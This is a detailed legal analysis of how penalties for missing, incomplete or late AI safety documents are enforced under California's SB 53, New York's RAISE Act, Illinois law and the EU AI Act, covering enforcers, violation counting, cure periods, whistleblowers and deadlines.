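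New York could also add to the list of documents without a new statute. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that companies send their frameworks directly to the office. The attorney general could probably seek the same penalties for a document required by those rules, although a company might argue that the document was not required "under this article".

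### Which New York authority imposes which penalty?

Accounts of the law differ on which authority can penalize which violations. MultiState describes the attorney general as the law's enforcer and mentions no penalty from the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the two authorities' penalties separately, but also describes the department's office as overseeing "implementation and enforcement of the law", which could suggest that the office can punish any violation. Wiley Rein includes a missing disclosure statement among the attorney general's grounds for penalties, while Davis Polk discusses that failure only in connection with the department.

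The statute lets the office penalize a company, after notice and a hearing, only for operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, giving false information in the statement, or not paying its share of the office's running costs. The attorney general has to go to court to seek penalties for a missing framework, transparency report or incident report.

Both authorities can probably penalize a company over its disclosure statement. The office's daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty", and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document required by the act. Wiley Rein's reading is the better one because a company cannot file a document with an office without sending it there, though a company could object that the law tells it to "file" the statement, not to "transmit" it.

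| Failure by a large frontier developer | Attorney general, through a court | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete framework, transparency report or internal-use summary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty |
| Unreported critical safety incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No penalty |
| Missing disclosure statement | Probably up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | $1,000 a day |
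| False information in the disclosure statement | Probably up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | $1,000 a day until the company corrects it |
| Unpaid share of the office's costs | No penalty | The amount owed |

The office can decide whether to impose the penalty, but it cannot adjust the $1,000 daily amount to reflect how serious the delay is. A company penalized for a full year without a statement would owe $365,000. The total would take 1,000 days to reach the $1 million that the attorney general can seek for a first violation.

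The office's power applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The act defines only a frontier model and a large frontier developer. A company might try to use this drafting flaw to avoid the daily penalty. But a court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, because the same sentence refers to the disclosure that the section requires, and only those developers have to file one. The Illinois law contains the same mistake.

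### Did injunctions survive the amendment?

The RAISE Act itself no longer provides for injunctive or declaratory relief. Its new penalty section allows only financial penalties, even for operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement. The European Commission, by contrast, can ask a provider to withdraw its model from the market.

The attorney general might still obtain an injunction under another law. The amendment preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and New York's Executive Law has a general provision against persistent fraud or illegality in business. In the New York State Senate's online edition, another article of the General Business Law treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under that provision and expressly allows the attorney general to stop them by injunction, but the RAISE Act does not link its own violations to the Executive Law in this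 way.

A company would argue that legislators removed the injunction on purpose and that the attorney general should not be able to obtain one by other means. The attorney general could answer that legislators also chose to preserve existing remedies. That answer seems persuasive against a company that repeatedly withholds its documents, because the general provision already covers repeated illegality. It would be much weaker in a case over a single missing report.

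The California and Illinois penalty sections do not mention injunctions. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have allowed them. Illinois does, however, preserve remedies under existing law.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly adopted New York's maximum penalties, which are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large frontier developer owes these penalties if it breaks any of the four rules also found in California's law. Illinois added a fifth ground, which is failing to have an independent auditor check the developer's compliance. The money goes into a fund of the attorney general's office.

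Illinois's emergency management agency can impose penalties of $1,000 a day over the disclosure statement, on the same terms as in New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a Skadden client memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, omit this power and say that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general's exclusive right covers only penalties "described in this Section", meaning the section with the $1 million and $3 million ceilings, and the agency's power comes from a different section.

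Illinois requires large frontier developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, but California and New York do not. A company that publishes its usual system card as a scanned image could therefore comply in California but not in Illinois. A court would probably regard the formatting error as minor, but the company could easily have avoided it.

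Illinois's penalty section takes effect in 2027, a year before its framework duty, but it covers any large frontier developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework". Most of these companies will already have a framework because of California's law, so the Illinois attorney general could argue that breaking it in 2027 is punishable in Illinois too. The company would have the better argument, since Illinois does not require anyone to comply with a framework before 2028, and it would make little sense to penalize a company for something it had no duty to do.

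### What an Illinois audit could uncover

The audits matter most for the confidential summaries of internal-use risks, which outsiders cannot check. An auditor can ask for the company's schedule, its list of internal risk assessments and a copy of every summary it sent, then compare them. If the company assessed a model in March but never sent a summary, the auditor should notice.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

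The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must explain the reasons for each material deviation and recommend improvements. The redacted copy gives the attorney general, the official who can sue, an independent account of the missing document, possibly with the company's explanation of why it is missing.

Redaction should not hide the fact that the company skipped a quarterly summary. The company may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and the omission itself fits none of these reasons. Details of the risk that the summary should have described might fit one, so the public could learn that the summary is missing without learning those details.

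An auditor could still leave some failures out of the report, because only material deviations have to appear. An auditor might decide, for example, that a summary sent ten days late is not material. The statute also limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering compliance with the act's obligations generally. Incident reports and disclosure statements are in other sections. An auditor could still come across an unreported incident when checking whether the company follows its framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

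The first audit results may take some time to appear because the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The company has 30 days to publish the report after receiving it, so the report from an audit that begins late in 2028 could come out in 2029. The law also does not specify whether the first audit must review transparency reports from 2027.

A company that skips the audit commits a violation, but probably only one. Without an audit, it never receives a report, so the deadline for publishing the report never arrives. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which could reveal missing documents before developers have to tell the attorney general about them.

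A company uses the same transparency report on its website for all three states, so an Illinois audit that finds the report incomplete could also alert the attorneys general of California and New York.

### How many violations does a company commit?

None of the three laws defines what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts them. The simplest approach is to count documents. Each penalty section refers to a failure to publish or transmit "a compliant document", and the singular suggests one violation for each missing document. On that reading, a company with neither a framework nor a transparency report has committed two violations, while a company whose transparency report lacks three required summaries has committed one.

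A company needs one framework for all its frontier models, so a missing framework is a single violation however many models it has. But it needs a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, so if it launches three models on the same day without any reports, the attorney general can argue for three violations.

The answer is less clear if the company publishes one incomplete system card for all three models. The company would say that it published one defective document. The attorney general would reply that the duty applies to each model and that the company chose to combine three reports. The attorney general's position fits the wording better, because the duty arises each time a company deploys a new model. If the company's argument succeeded, a company could also lower its maximum penalty by merging its documents.

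Companies also have some control over the number of violations. They often update their models after launch, but an updated model needs a new report only if it has been "substantially modified", and each company's framework must explain how it decides that. A company that sets a high threshold will owe fewer reports and can therefore commit fewer violations. If it sets a low threshold and then ignores it, the attorney general could argue that it has also broken its own framework.

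One omission might count as two violations. Suppose a company's framework promises a transparency report at every launch, and the company launches a model without one. It has failed to publish a document that the law requires and failed to comply with its framework. The sections list their grounds with "or" and do not settle whether the attorney general can collect for both. A court might well refuse to allow both penalties, since the company made only one mistake. A false public statement that the report exists would be easier to count separately, because the company would have done something beyond failing to publish.

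The New York and Illinois laws also do not define when a violation is "subsequent". The term could cover any violation that follows an earlier one, or only a violation committed after a court has penalised the company for an earlier one, which is how many laws treat repeat offenders. The Illinois text slightly favours the broader reading because it caps the penalty at $1 million for "the first violation", and only one violation can be the first. New York's section refers to "a first violation", which is less definite. Neither state sets a period after which an old violation stops counting, so a missed report in 2027 could raise the maximum penalty for another in 2035.

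The difference is large when several documents are missing. Suppose a company launches three models without transparency reports and also misses two quarterly summaries, so that five documents are missing. If all three laws apply, the maximum penalties are:

| How the court counts | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five omissions as one violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |
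| Five violations, with a higher maximum only after an earlier judgment | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Five violations, with the higher maximum from the second one onwards | $5 million | $13 million | $13 million | $31 million |

None of the three laws provides for offsetting one state's penalty against another's. A single missing transparency report could cost the company up to $3 million in total, even though publishing it once would satisfy all three states. A court could order much less in each case, since the amount depends on severity. None of the three sections sets a daily amount for a missing framework, transparency report or summary.

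### No cure period in any state

None of the three laws gives a company time to correct a violation and avoid the penalty. California's legislators considered the industry's request for a 60-day cure period but did not include one. New York and Illinois copied California's grounds for penalties and did not add a cure period either.

The RAISE Act gives companies no cure period, so the attorney general could sue over a missing transparency report without any warning. New York's legislature has included a cure period in a different article of the same code. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 778-DDD* requires the attorney general to send a letter that identifies the alleged violation and sets a time for correcting it. The attorney general can go to court only if the company continues the violation after that time.

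The notice and hearing that come before a daily penalty in New York and Illinois are not a cure period. A company that files its disclosure statement as soon as it receives the notice stops the penalty from growing, but the office or agency may still charge it for the days already passed.

Some of the duties allow a little flexibility. A company has 30 days to publish a changed framework, and it can amend an incident report when it learns more. It can therefore send a short report by the deadline and add details later, which partly answers the industry's complaint that a company may not know all the facts in time. If a company misses a deadline, correcting the violation promptly should make it less severe and may persuade an attorney general not to sue, but the company has no legal right to either form of leniency.

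## Who can bring a case, and what can outsiders do?

Only public authorities can seek a fine or civil penalty for a missing safety document. The European Commission and California's attorney general each act alone, while New York and Illinois divide the work between the attorney general and a state agency. Customers, employees and watchdog groups can report what they know, and in California a general law on unfair business practices may let some of them sue.

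### How the Commission finds a missing document

National regulators enforce large parts of the AI Act, but the European Commission has sole charge of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Recital 162* gives the reason as making the best use of centralized expertise at EU level. The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, based on what its monitoring finds, or at a national regulator's request.

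The office can easily check whether a signatory's Model Report arrived by launch day, because model launches are public, but it has to ask for the technical documentation. A provider that never sent its Article 52 notice is harder to catch, because the office may not know that the model has crossed the threshold.

The AI Office had 145 people in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

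Christoph cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If all 38 new recruits joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. They would also spend some of their time on finished AI systems, many of which the office now supervises.

### California's eight positions

California's attorney general can check the public documents on a company's website. The confidential ones go to the Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, that office may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other state agencies, but the clause does not list the summaries of internal-use risks. Only staff with a specific need to know may read those summaries. The office could presumably tell the attorney general that a summary never arrived, since that would reveal nothing confidential, but the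 law does not require it to.

The attorney general also has no register of the companies that SB 53 covers. Revenue is often public, but the computing power used to train a model may not be. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's request for information, so the attorney general has to use general investigative powers to demand documents.

California's governor proposed giving the attorney general's department eight positions and $2.2 million in 2026–27 to implement SB 53, and $2.1 million a year afterwards, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposed budget also included two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to set up its reporting channels. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests.

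The department had said it could not implement the law without new money, according to a Senate floor analysis of SB 53. It planned to hire attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries for its Consumer Protection Section. Its estimate included the cost of setting up a reporting system and reviewing incident reports, but the final law gave that work to the Office of Emergency Services. The number of positions stayed at eight, so staff may have more time for investigations.

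The SB 53 money would support roughly two to four lawsuits at once if each cost as much as the department's planned cases against illegal online gambling. In the same budget, the department asked for three positions and $1.1 million a year for the gambling cases, and expected to run one or two at a time, each lasting about three years. A lawsuit over a missing web page should be simpler than one against a gambling operation, but the SB 53 staff will also have other work, such as a yearly report on whistleblower complaints.

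Staff who bring cases for California's attorney general may get help from colleagues. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that he was "beefing up" his office's expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His department estimated that a separate bill, the California Legislature's *SB 69*, would require 28 positions and $7 million a year, including outside experts to advise and train its AI staff.

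### New York and Illinois

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will know from the disclosure statements which companies to watch. Davis Polk notes that the office can also pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general. New York's attorney general therefore has a clearer way to get the confidential documents than California's does.

Large frontier developers pay the office's running costs, so the office should depend less on a yearly state budget than California's eight positions do. The developers' payments do not fund the attorney general.

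In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly and does not have to wait for a referral. From 2028, the audits should help identify missing summaries. The attorney general's office keeps the penalties, which could help fund later cases.

| Enforcer | What it receives or can look up | What it must request or learn from others | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Notices, signatories' frameworks and Model Reports, incident reports, training summaries | Technical documentation | 34 compliance and 38 safety staff; 38 more posts proposed for the AI Office |
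| California attorney general | Frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, held by the Office of Emergency Services | Eight positions and $2.2 million in the proposed 2026–27 budget |
| New York attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Public documents; the department also receives all the confidential ones | The attorney general needs the department to pass on confidential documents | Large frontier developers pay the department's costs |
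| Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency | Public documents, incident reports; audit reports from 2028 | Missing summaries, mainly through audits | Penalties go to a fund of the attorney general's office |

### Complaints and alerts in the EU

Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model, called downstream providers, have a right to complain to the European Commission under Article 89 of the AI Act. They must describe the facts, cite the provisions concerned and explain why they think the model's provider broke them. Under the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must email a signed form, with evidence where possible. The Commission promises to examine the information, but Article 89 does not oblige it to open a case.

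Downstream providers can see only some of the documents. The model's provider must give them certain technical information, and they can look for the public summary of training content, so they would notice if either was missing. They do not receive the Model Report.

The Commission's page limits complaints to breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the Act's right to complain covers any "infringement of this Regulation", according to the copy on ai-act-law.eu. A downstream provider that suspects that an Article 52 notice is missing could therefore argue that the Commission must accept its complaint.

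Many potential complainants may prefer to keep quiet. They must give their names, and the provider they accuse can gain access to the file when it defends itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A start-up whose product runs on one company's model has reason not to accuse that company of breaking the law.

Consumer groups and ordinary users have no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone, but it covers AI systems and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A group that finds no training summary on a provider's website can still write to the AI Office. The official who spoke to Soares said the office would monitor concerns from EU citizens.

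The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. At least half the members plus one must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close it without acting, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

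The panel can issue an alert only if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*, so a missing document is not enough by itself. But an alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk could expose a provider that never notified the Commission of it. After informing the AI Board, the Commission could then use its powers to request the model's documentation.

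### What employees can report

Employees are often the only people outside the regulator who could know that a confidential document is missing. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a model provider, who can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office should tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about their report.

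Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it may do little for someone dismissed in San Francisco. California's new protections under SB 53 might not help either, because they cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but do not mention foreign regulators.

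The protection is stronger for employees who report violations of California's own law, SB 53. They need reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, but they don't have to show that anyone is in danger. This covers employees of smaller frontier developers too. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

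SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protections shortly before the bill passed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A web editor who knows that a transparency report never went online, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

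SB 53 itself provides for only one kind of private lawsuit, brought by an employee who suffers retaliation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes it as a private right of action with fee-shifting, meaning a losing company may have to pay the employee's legal fees. If the employee shows that their whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee cannot use this lawsuit to collect a penalty for the missing document.

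Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says that relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. That may be right for the new section alone, but the section also preserves remedies under other state laws, so an employee might claim lost wages under one of those.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk. Employees there must rely on general employment law, even though New York asks for nearly the same confidential documents as California.

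### What watchdog groups can do

Watchdog groups can check a company's website against the law and publish what they find. They can also send their findings to an attorney general, who is free to ignore them. The Midas Project, which supported SB 53 in the Legislature, has already publicly alleged violations of the law.

They cannot do the same for confidential documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so a records request will not produce them. A group could instead request a list of the dates when the state received the summaries. The exemption does not clearly cover such a list, although the state might find another reason to refuse.

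Members of the public may report critical safety incidents in California and New York, but officials do not have to review their reports. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must publish yearly figures on reports from employees. Both sets of figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may learn how many reports there were but not which companies they concerned.

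### Should public authorities have a monopoly?

A single enforcer is more likely than several to treat the same omission the same way. Christoph contrasts the Commission's role with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced unevenly, some of them lacking resources. A single office can also build the technical knowledge to tell a serious gap from a trivial one.

In the United States, companies have another reason to want private lawsuits barred. The state laws have no cure period and do not require intent or negligence. If anyone could sue for up to $1 million, lawyers could search transparency reports for an unlisted supported language or a missing contact address and demand a settlement. An attorney general has little reason to spend eight people's time on such omissions.

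The drawback of relying on one office is that a company can escape a penalty if that office is busy with something else. SB 53 accounts for eight of the roughly 6,100 positions in the budget of the California attorney general's department, and the same budget proposed an extra $10 million a year for legal disputes with the federal government. When Attorney General Bonta spoke to Reuters about AI, he stressed sexual images and chatbots that harm children, which are more visible problems than a late risk summary.

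Political pressure can also discourage an enforcer. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Under the AI Act, those groups cannot bring a penalty case themselves if the Commission does not act.

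Private lawsuits would help most when a company fails to publish a required document, because anyone can prove the omission with a screenshot. They would help much less with confidential documents, because outsiders rarely know when one is missing. A law that let private parties seek only a court order to publish, with no payment, would remove most of the incentive for opportunistic suits. None of the three states chose that option in its AI law, and New York expressly rules out private suits under the RAISE Act.

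### Could California's Unfair Competition Law open another route?

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts generally let plaintiffs treat a breach of another statute as the "unlawful" practice. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue, as can anyone who has lost money or property because of the practice. The San Francisco city attorney might therefore try to sue a local company that published no transparency report.

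The obstacle to a suit under California's Unfair Competition Law is SB 53's rule that its civil penalty is recoverable in an action "brought only by the Attorney General". But that rule refers to "a civil penalty described in this section" and does not mention other lawsuits over the same breach. SB 53 also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes the Unfair Competition Law.

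Two California Supreme Court decisions support this reading. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the court let a private company sue under the Unfair Competition Law over cigarette sales to minors, although the ban itself left enforcement to public lawyers. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), it allowed a claim based on a federal banking law from which Congress had removed the right to sue privately. The court makes an exception when another statute actually bars the claim, so the outcome would depend on whether the word "only" does that.

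A company would argue that SB 53 rules out a district attorney's lawsuit, because the Legislature chose one enforcer and one penalty that rises with severity, and the lawsuit would get around both choices. The company could add that SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk, which suggests that legislators wanted one policy for the whole state. That argument is weaker, because the clause concerns laws that cities and counties adopt, and a city attorney would be suing under a state law.

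SB 53 also lacks the kind of provision legislators put in California's consumer privacy law, which expressly prevents people from using its violations as the basis for a private lawsuit under another law. Latham & Watkins and Regulatory Oversight both correctly say that the attorney general enforces SB 53's penalties, but that does not settle whether others can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Local prosecutors seem to have the better argument, especially if they ask only for an order to publish the document.

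They could also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is trivial for one missing report, but the total could grow if a court counted one violation per affected customer. The order would usually matter more, since SB 53's penalty section does not provide for one. The attorney general could ask for the same order without dispute over the word "only".

Private plaintiffs would find it harder. A business customer would have to show that it lost money because of the breach, for example by paying for a model it would have rejected if it had seen the required risk summary. It could recover only what it had paid, not damages or penalties.

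A watchdog group might find it easier to prove a loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can lose money or property by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice. The work has to serve the organisation's existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit. A group that already monitored AI companies and spent weeks responding to a missing framework could try to meet that test and ask a court to order publication.

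The Unfair Competition Law could also apply to the smaller frontier developers that are not subject to SB 53's penalties. A lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law may be the only way to make one of them publish a transparency report.

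## Is a document that appears late still a violation?

Under all four laws, a company that publishes or files a required document late has probably still committed a violation, though producing the document can reduce the penalty. This is clearest for incident reports in the three states and for deadlines in the EU's AI Act itself. It is less certain for the states' transparency reports, because the state penalty clauses do not mention lateness. Missing a deadline in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is not in itself a violation.

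### California's transparency report

California law requires a company to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. If customers can use the model before the report is posted, the company can no longer meet that requirement by publishing later. On this reading, the violation is complete on launch day, and later publication only makes it less severe, which should lower the penalty.

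A company that published late could argue that California penalizes failing to publish a document, not publishing it late. The penalty section, available on Public.Law, applies to a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document". For incidents, it covers a failure to report "as required by" the section that contains the 15-day limit. The company could argue that legislators tied the penalty to a deadline for incident reports but not for documents, and that "compliant" describes what a document contains, not when it appears.

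The attorney general would have the better argument. The clause covers documents "required to be published" under the chapter, and the chapter requires this one by the time of release. If later publication erased the violation, a company could withhold its report for a year and avoid a penalty by posting it the day after being sued. Legislators did not grant the 60-day cure period that industry groups wanted, so they are unlikely to have intended an unlimited one. The present tense of "fails" does not help the company either. The same sentence covers a company that "makes a statement" in breach of the rule on false statements, and a company that later withdraws a false statement has still made it.

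SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a late report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the exception as a limit on the ban on false statements.

In California, a company that becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January gets no grace period for its framework, so a framework published on 15 January is two weeks late. The company can move its quarterly summaries of internal-use risks to a longer schedule, if it is reasonable, by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. It should write before the next summary is due, since a later letter would probably not excuse the missed summary.

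### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's wording on missing documents, so companies can make the same argument there. But both states' acts also contain a clause, absent from California's law, that supports the stricter reading that a late document is still a violation. The clause sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company "fails to file" a disclosure statement, so a company that files 40 days late can owe $40,000. "Fails to file" plainly includes filing late there, and a court would need a reason to read "fails to publish" differently elsewhere in the same act.

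New York's legislators also wrote that disclosures are necessary to provide "timely and accurate information". A company could argue that if legislators had wanted to punish late documents, they would have written "timely" in the main penalty section too. They used the word in the clause on running costs, which in both states penalizes a developer that "fails to timely pay" its share. This is a fair point about the drafting, but it does not explain the daily penalty.

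New York's office may also let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a company that plans to do this must notify the office. If it then misses the federal deadline, it has also violated New York's act.

Whether a late document is a violation in 2027 depends on when each duty begins. New York's transparency duty arises when a company deploys a model, so a model released in December 2026 needs no New York report unless the company later releases a substantially modified version. In Illinois, the framework duty begins in 2028, but the subsection on transparency reports contains no such delay, so a late transparency report can break the law a year before a missing framework can.

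Illinois's rule on quarterly summaries is also less clear than California's. A company may specify another reasonable schedule "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. If a company switches to six-monthly summaries without asking, the agency could consider every second quarterly summary missing.

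### Does each day count as another violation?

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million "per violation" but does not define a violation or mention days. If each day of delay were a separate violation, publishing a report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million instead of $1 million.

Other California penalty clauses set daily penalties. One in California's *Health and Safety Code* allows up to $5,000 "for each day of violation". A company could argue that legislators would have used those words in SB 53 if they had wanted a daily count. *Jarman v. HCR Manorcare, Inc* (2020), a California Supreme Court case about nursing homes, offers some support. Because related clauses contained the words "per violation", the court inferred that legislators had deliberately left them out of the penalty clause in question. The inference is weaker for SB 53 because the daily penalty in the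 Health and Safety Code has nothing to do with AI.

The attorney general would look to consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law set penalties of up to $2,500 for "each violation", but they also don't define a violation. In *People v Overstock*, an online retailer had shown customers misleading comparison prices for years. The trial judge considered counting the Californians who saw the advertisements, the sales made through the offending pages, or the days on which the company broke the law. The first two methods would have produced penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Partly for that reason, the judge counted days, at $3,500 a day until October 2008 and $2,000 a day after that. The California Court of Appeal upheld the $6.8 million total in 2017, according to the law firm Severson & Werson.

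Counting violations by day was the lenient option for Overstock. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the company asked for a daily count. Its subsidiary Ethicon had sold pelvic mesh implants with misleading instructions and marketing, and the trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. The appeal court accepted that method but removed the penalties for conversations whose content had not been proved, leaving $302 million. The court explained that judges must decide case by case what counts as a single violation, because the consumer laws do not specify it.

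The Johnson & Johnson court also discussed *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a case about a misleading newspaper advertisement. The judges in *Olson* refused to count every copy of the newspaper as a violation, which could have produced a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute. They said the count should be reasonably related to what the advertiser gained or could have gained. An attorney general could apply that idea to a late transparency report, since each day of delay is another day of sales to customers who have not seen the risk summaries.

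The comparison is limited because Overstock and Ethicon kept making misleading statements to new customers, whereas a company that publishes late has missed one deadline for one document. The consumer laws also list the length of the misconduct as a factor in setting the penalty amount, separately from the number of violations. Under SB 53, a court can similarly treat a long delay as a more severe violation. If it also counted each day as a separate violation, it would penalize the company twice for the length of the delay.

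SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times the maximum under the consumer laws, which is another reason for caution. In the Overstock case, the California Court of Appeal considered *Hale v. Morgan*, a precedent that limits how far mandatory penalties can accumulate. But SB 53 does not fix the amount in advance, so a judge who counted days could keep the total down by setting a small sum for each day. Severson & Werson describes a case against a private university in which the trial court reached $22 million by imposing $9 for each misleading sales call, although it wrongly included calls made more than four years before the lawsuit.

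A California court would most likely treat one late report as one violation. The argument for a daily count is even weaker in New York and Illinois, where each act includes a daily penalty but applies it only to disclosure statements. If a local prosecutor sued under California's Unfair Competition Law instead, the consumer cases would apply directly. At $2,500 a day, the penalty for a report 30 days late could reach $75,000.

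### Late documents in the EU

In the EU, a late document is an infringement if the AI Act itself sets the deadline. For example, a provider that notifies the Commission five weeks after its model reached the systemic-risk threshold has broken Article 52, which allows two weeks at most. The Commission can still fine the provider after receiving the notice, because Article 101 uses the past tense "infringed" in the Commission's online edition. But it must show intent or negligence, and the fine should be smaller the sooner the provider ends the infringement by sending the notice.

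The Commission cannot fine a provider just because a Model Report is late or missing, since the deadline comes only from the voluntary Code of Practice. But it could use the delay as evidence, for example that the provider launched the model before it had finished assessing the risks.

A late incident report is stronger evidence of a violation. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days, so the code's deadlines are an obvious guide to what counts as undue. A signatory that takes 40 days to report a death, when the code allows 10, would struggle to defend the delay. Even a non-signatory might have to explain why it needed four times as long as its competitors had promised.

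When the Commission requests information under Article 91, it sets a deadline, and failing to comply with the request is a separate ground for a fine. Because the deadline is part of the request, a late answer can lead to a fine even if the provider wrote all its safety documents on time. A provider whose late answer was complete could still argue that it complied in the end.

### When does an answer arrive?

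The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also governs the procedure for fines, can determine whether an answer is late. Under Article 12, a time limit starts on the working day after the event that triggers it. If a provider receives a request on Friday 5 March 2027 and has ten days to answer, the first day is Monday 8 March and the last is 17 March. The rule also applies to time limits in the AI Act, such as the two weeks for an Article 52 notice.

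Article 13 lets the Commission extend a deadline it has set, but only if the provider asks before the deadline passes and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether extra time could harm the investigation. In the example above, a provider that asks on 18 March is too late.

Under Article 14, an electronic document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. Read literally, this rule makes a provider late if it uploads its answer at noon on 17 March and the Commission sends the acknowledgement the next morning. The provider should still escape a fine, because it did not cause the delay intentionally or negligently. Filing a few days early is safer.

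A document does not count as received if all or part of it is unusable, if it contains malware, or if the Commission cannot verify the electronic signature. One corrupted attachment could therefore invalidate an otherwise complete answer. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix it.

The regulation does not specify whether a repaired file keeps its original date. Fining a provider for using the time it was given to replace a corrupted attachment would make little sense. But a provider that knowingly sent an unreadable file to gain a few days could not expect the same treatment. If electronic filing is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the provider may use registered mail and, if that fails too, deliver the documents by hand. The filing date is then the date of delivery.

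### How long can the Commission wait?

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Under Article 10, that period starts only on the day that continuing or repeated conduct ends. A provider that never publishes its summary of training content could therefore still be fined 20 years later. Publishing late starts the five-year period, which gives a provider another reason to publish even after a long delay.

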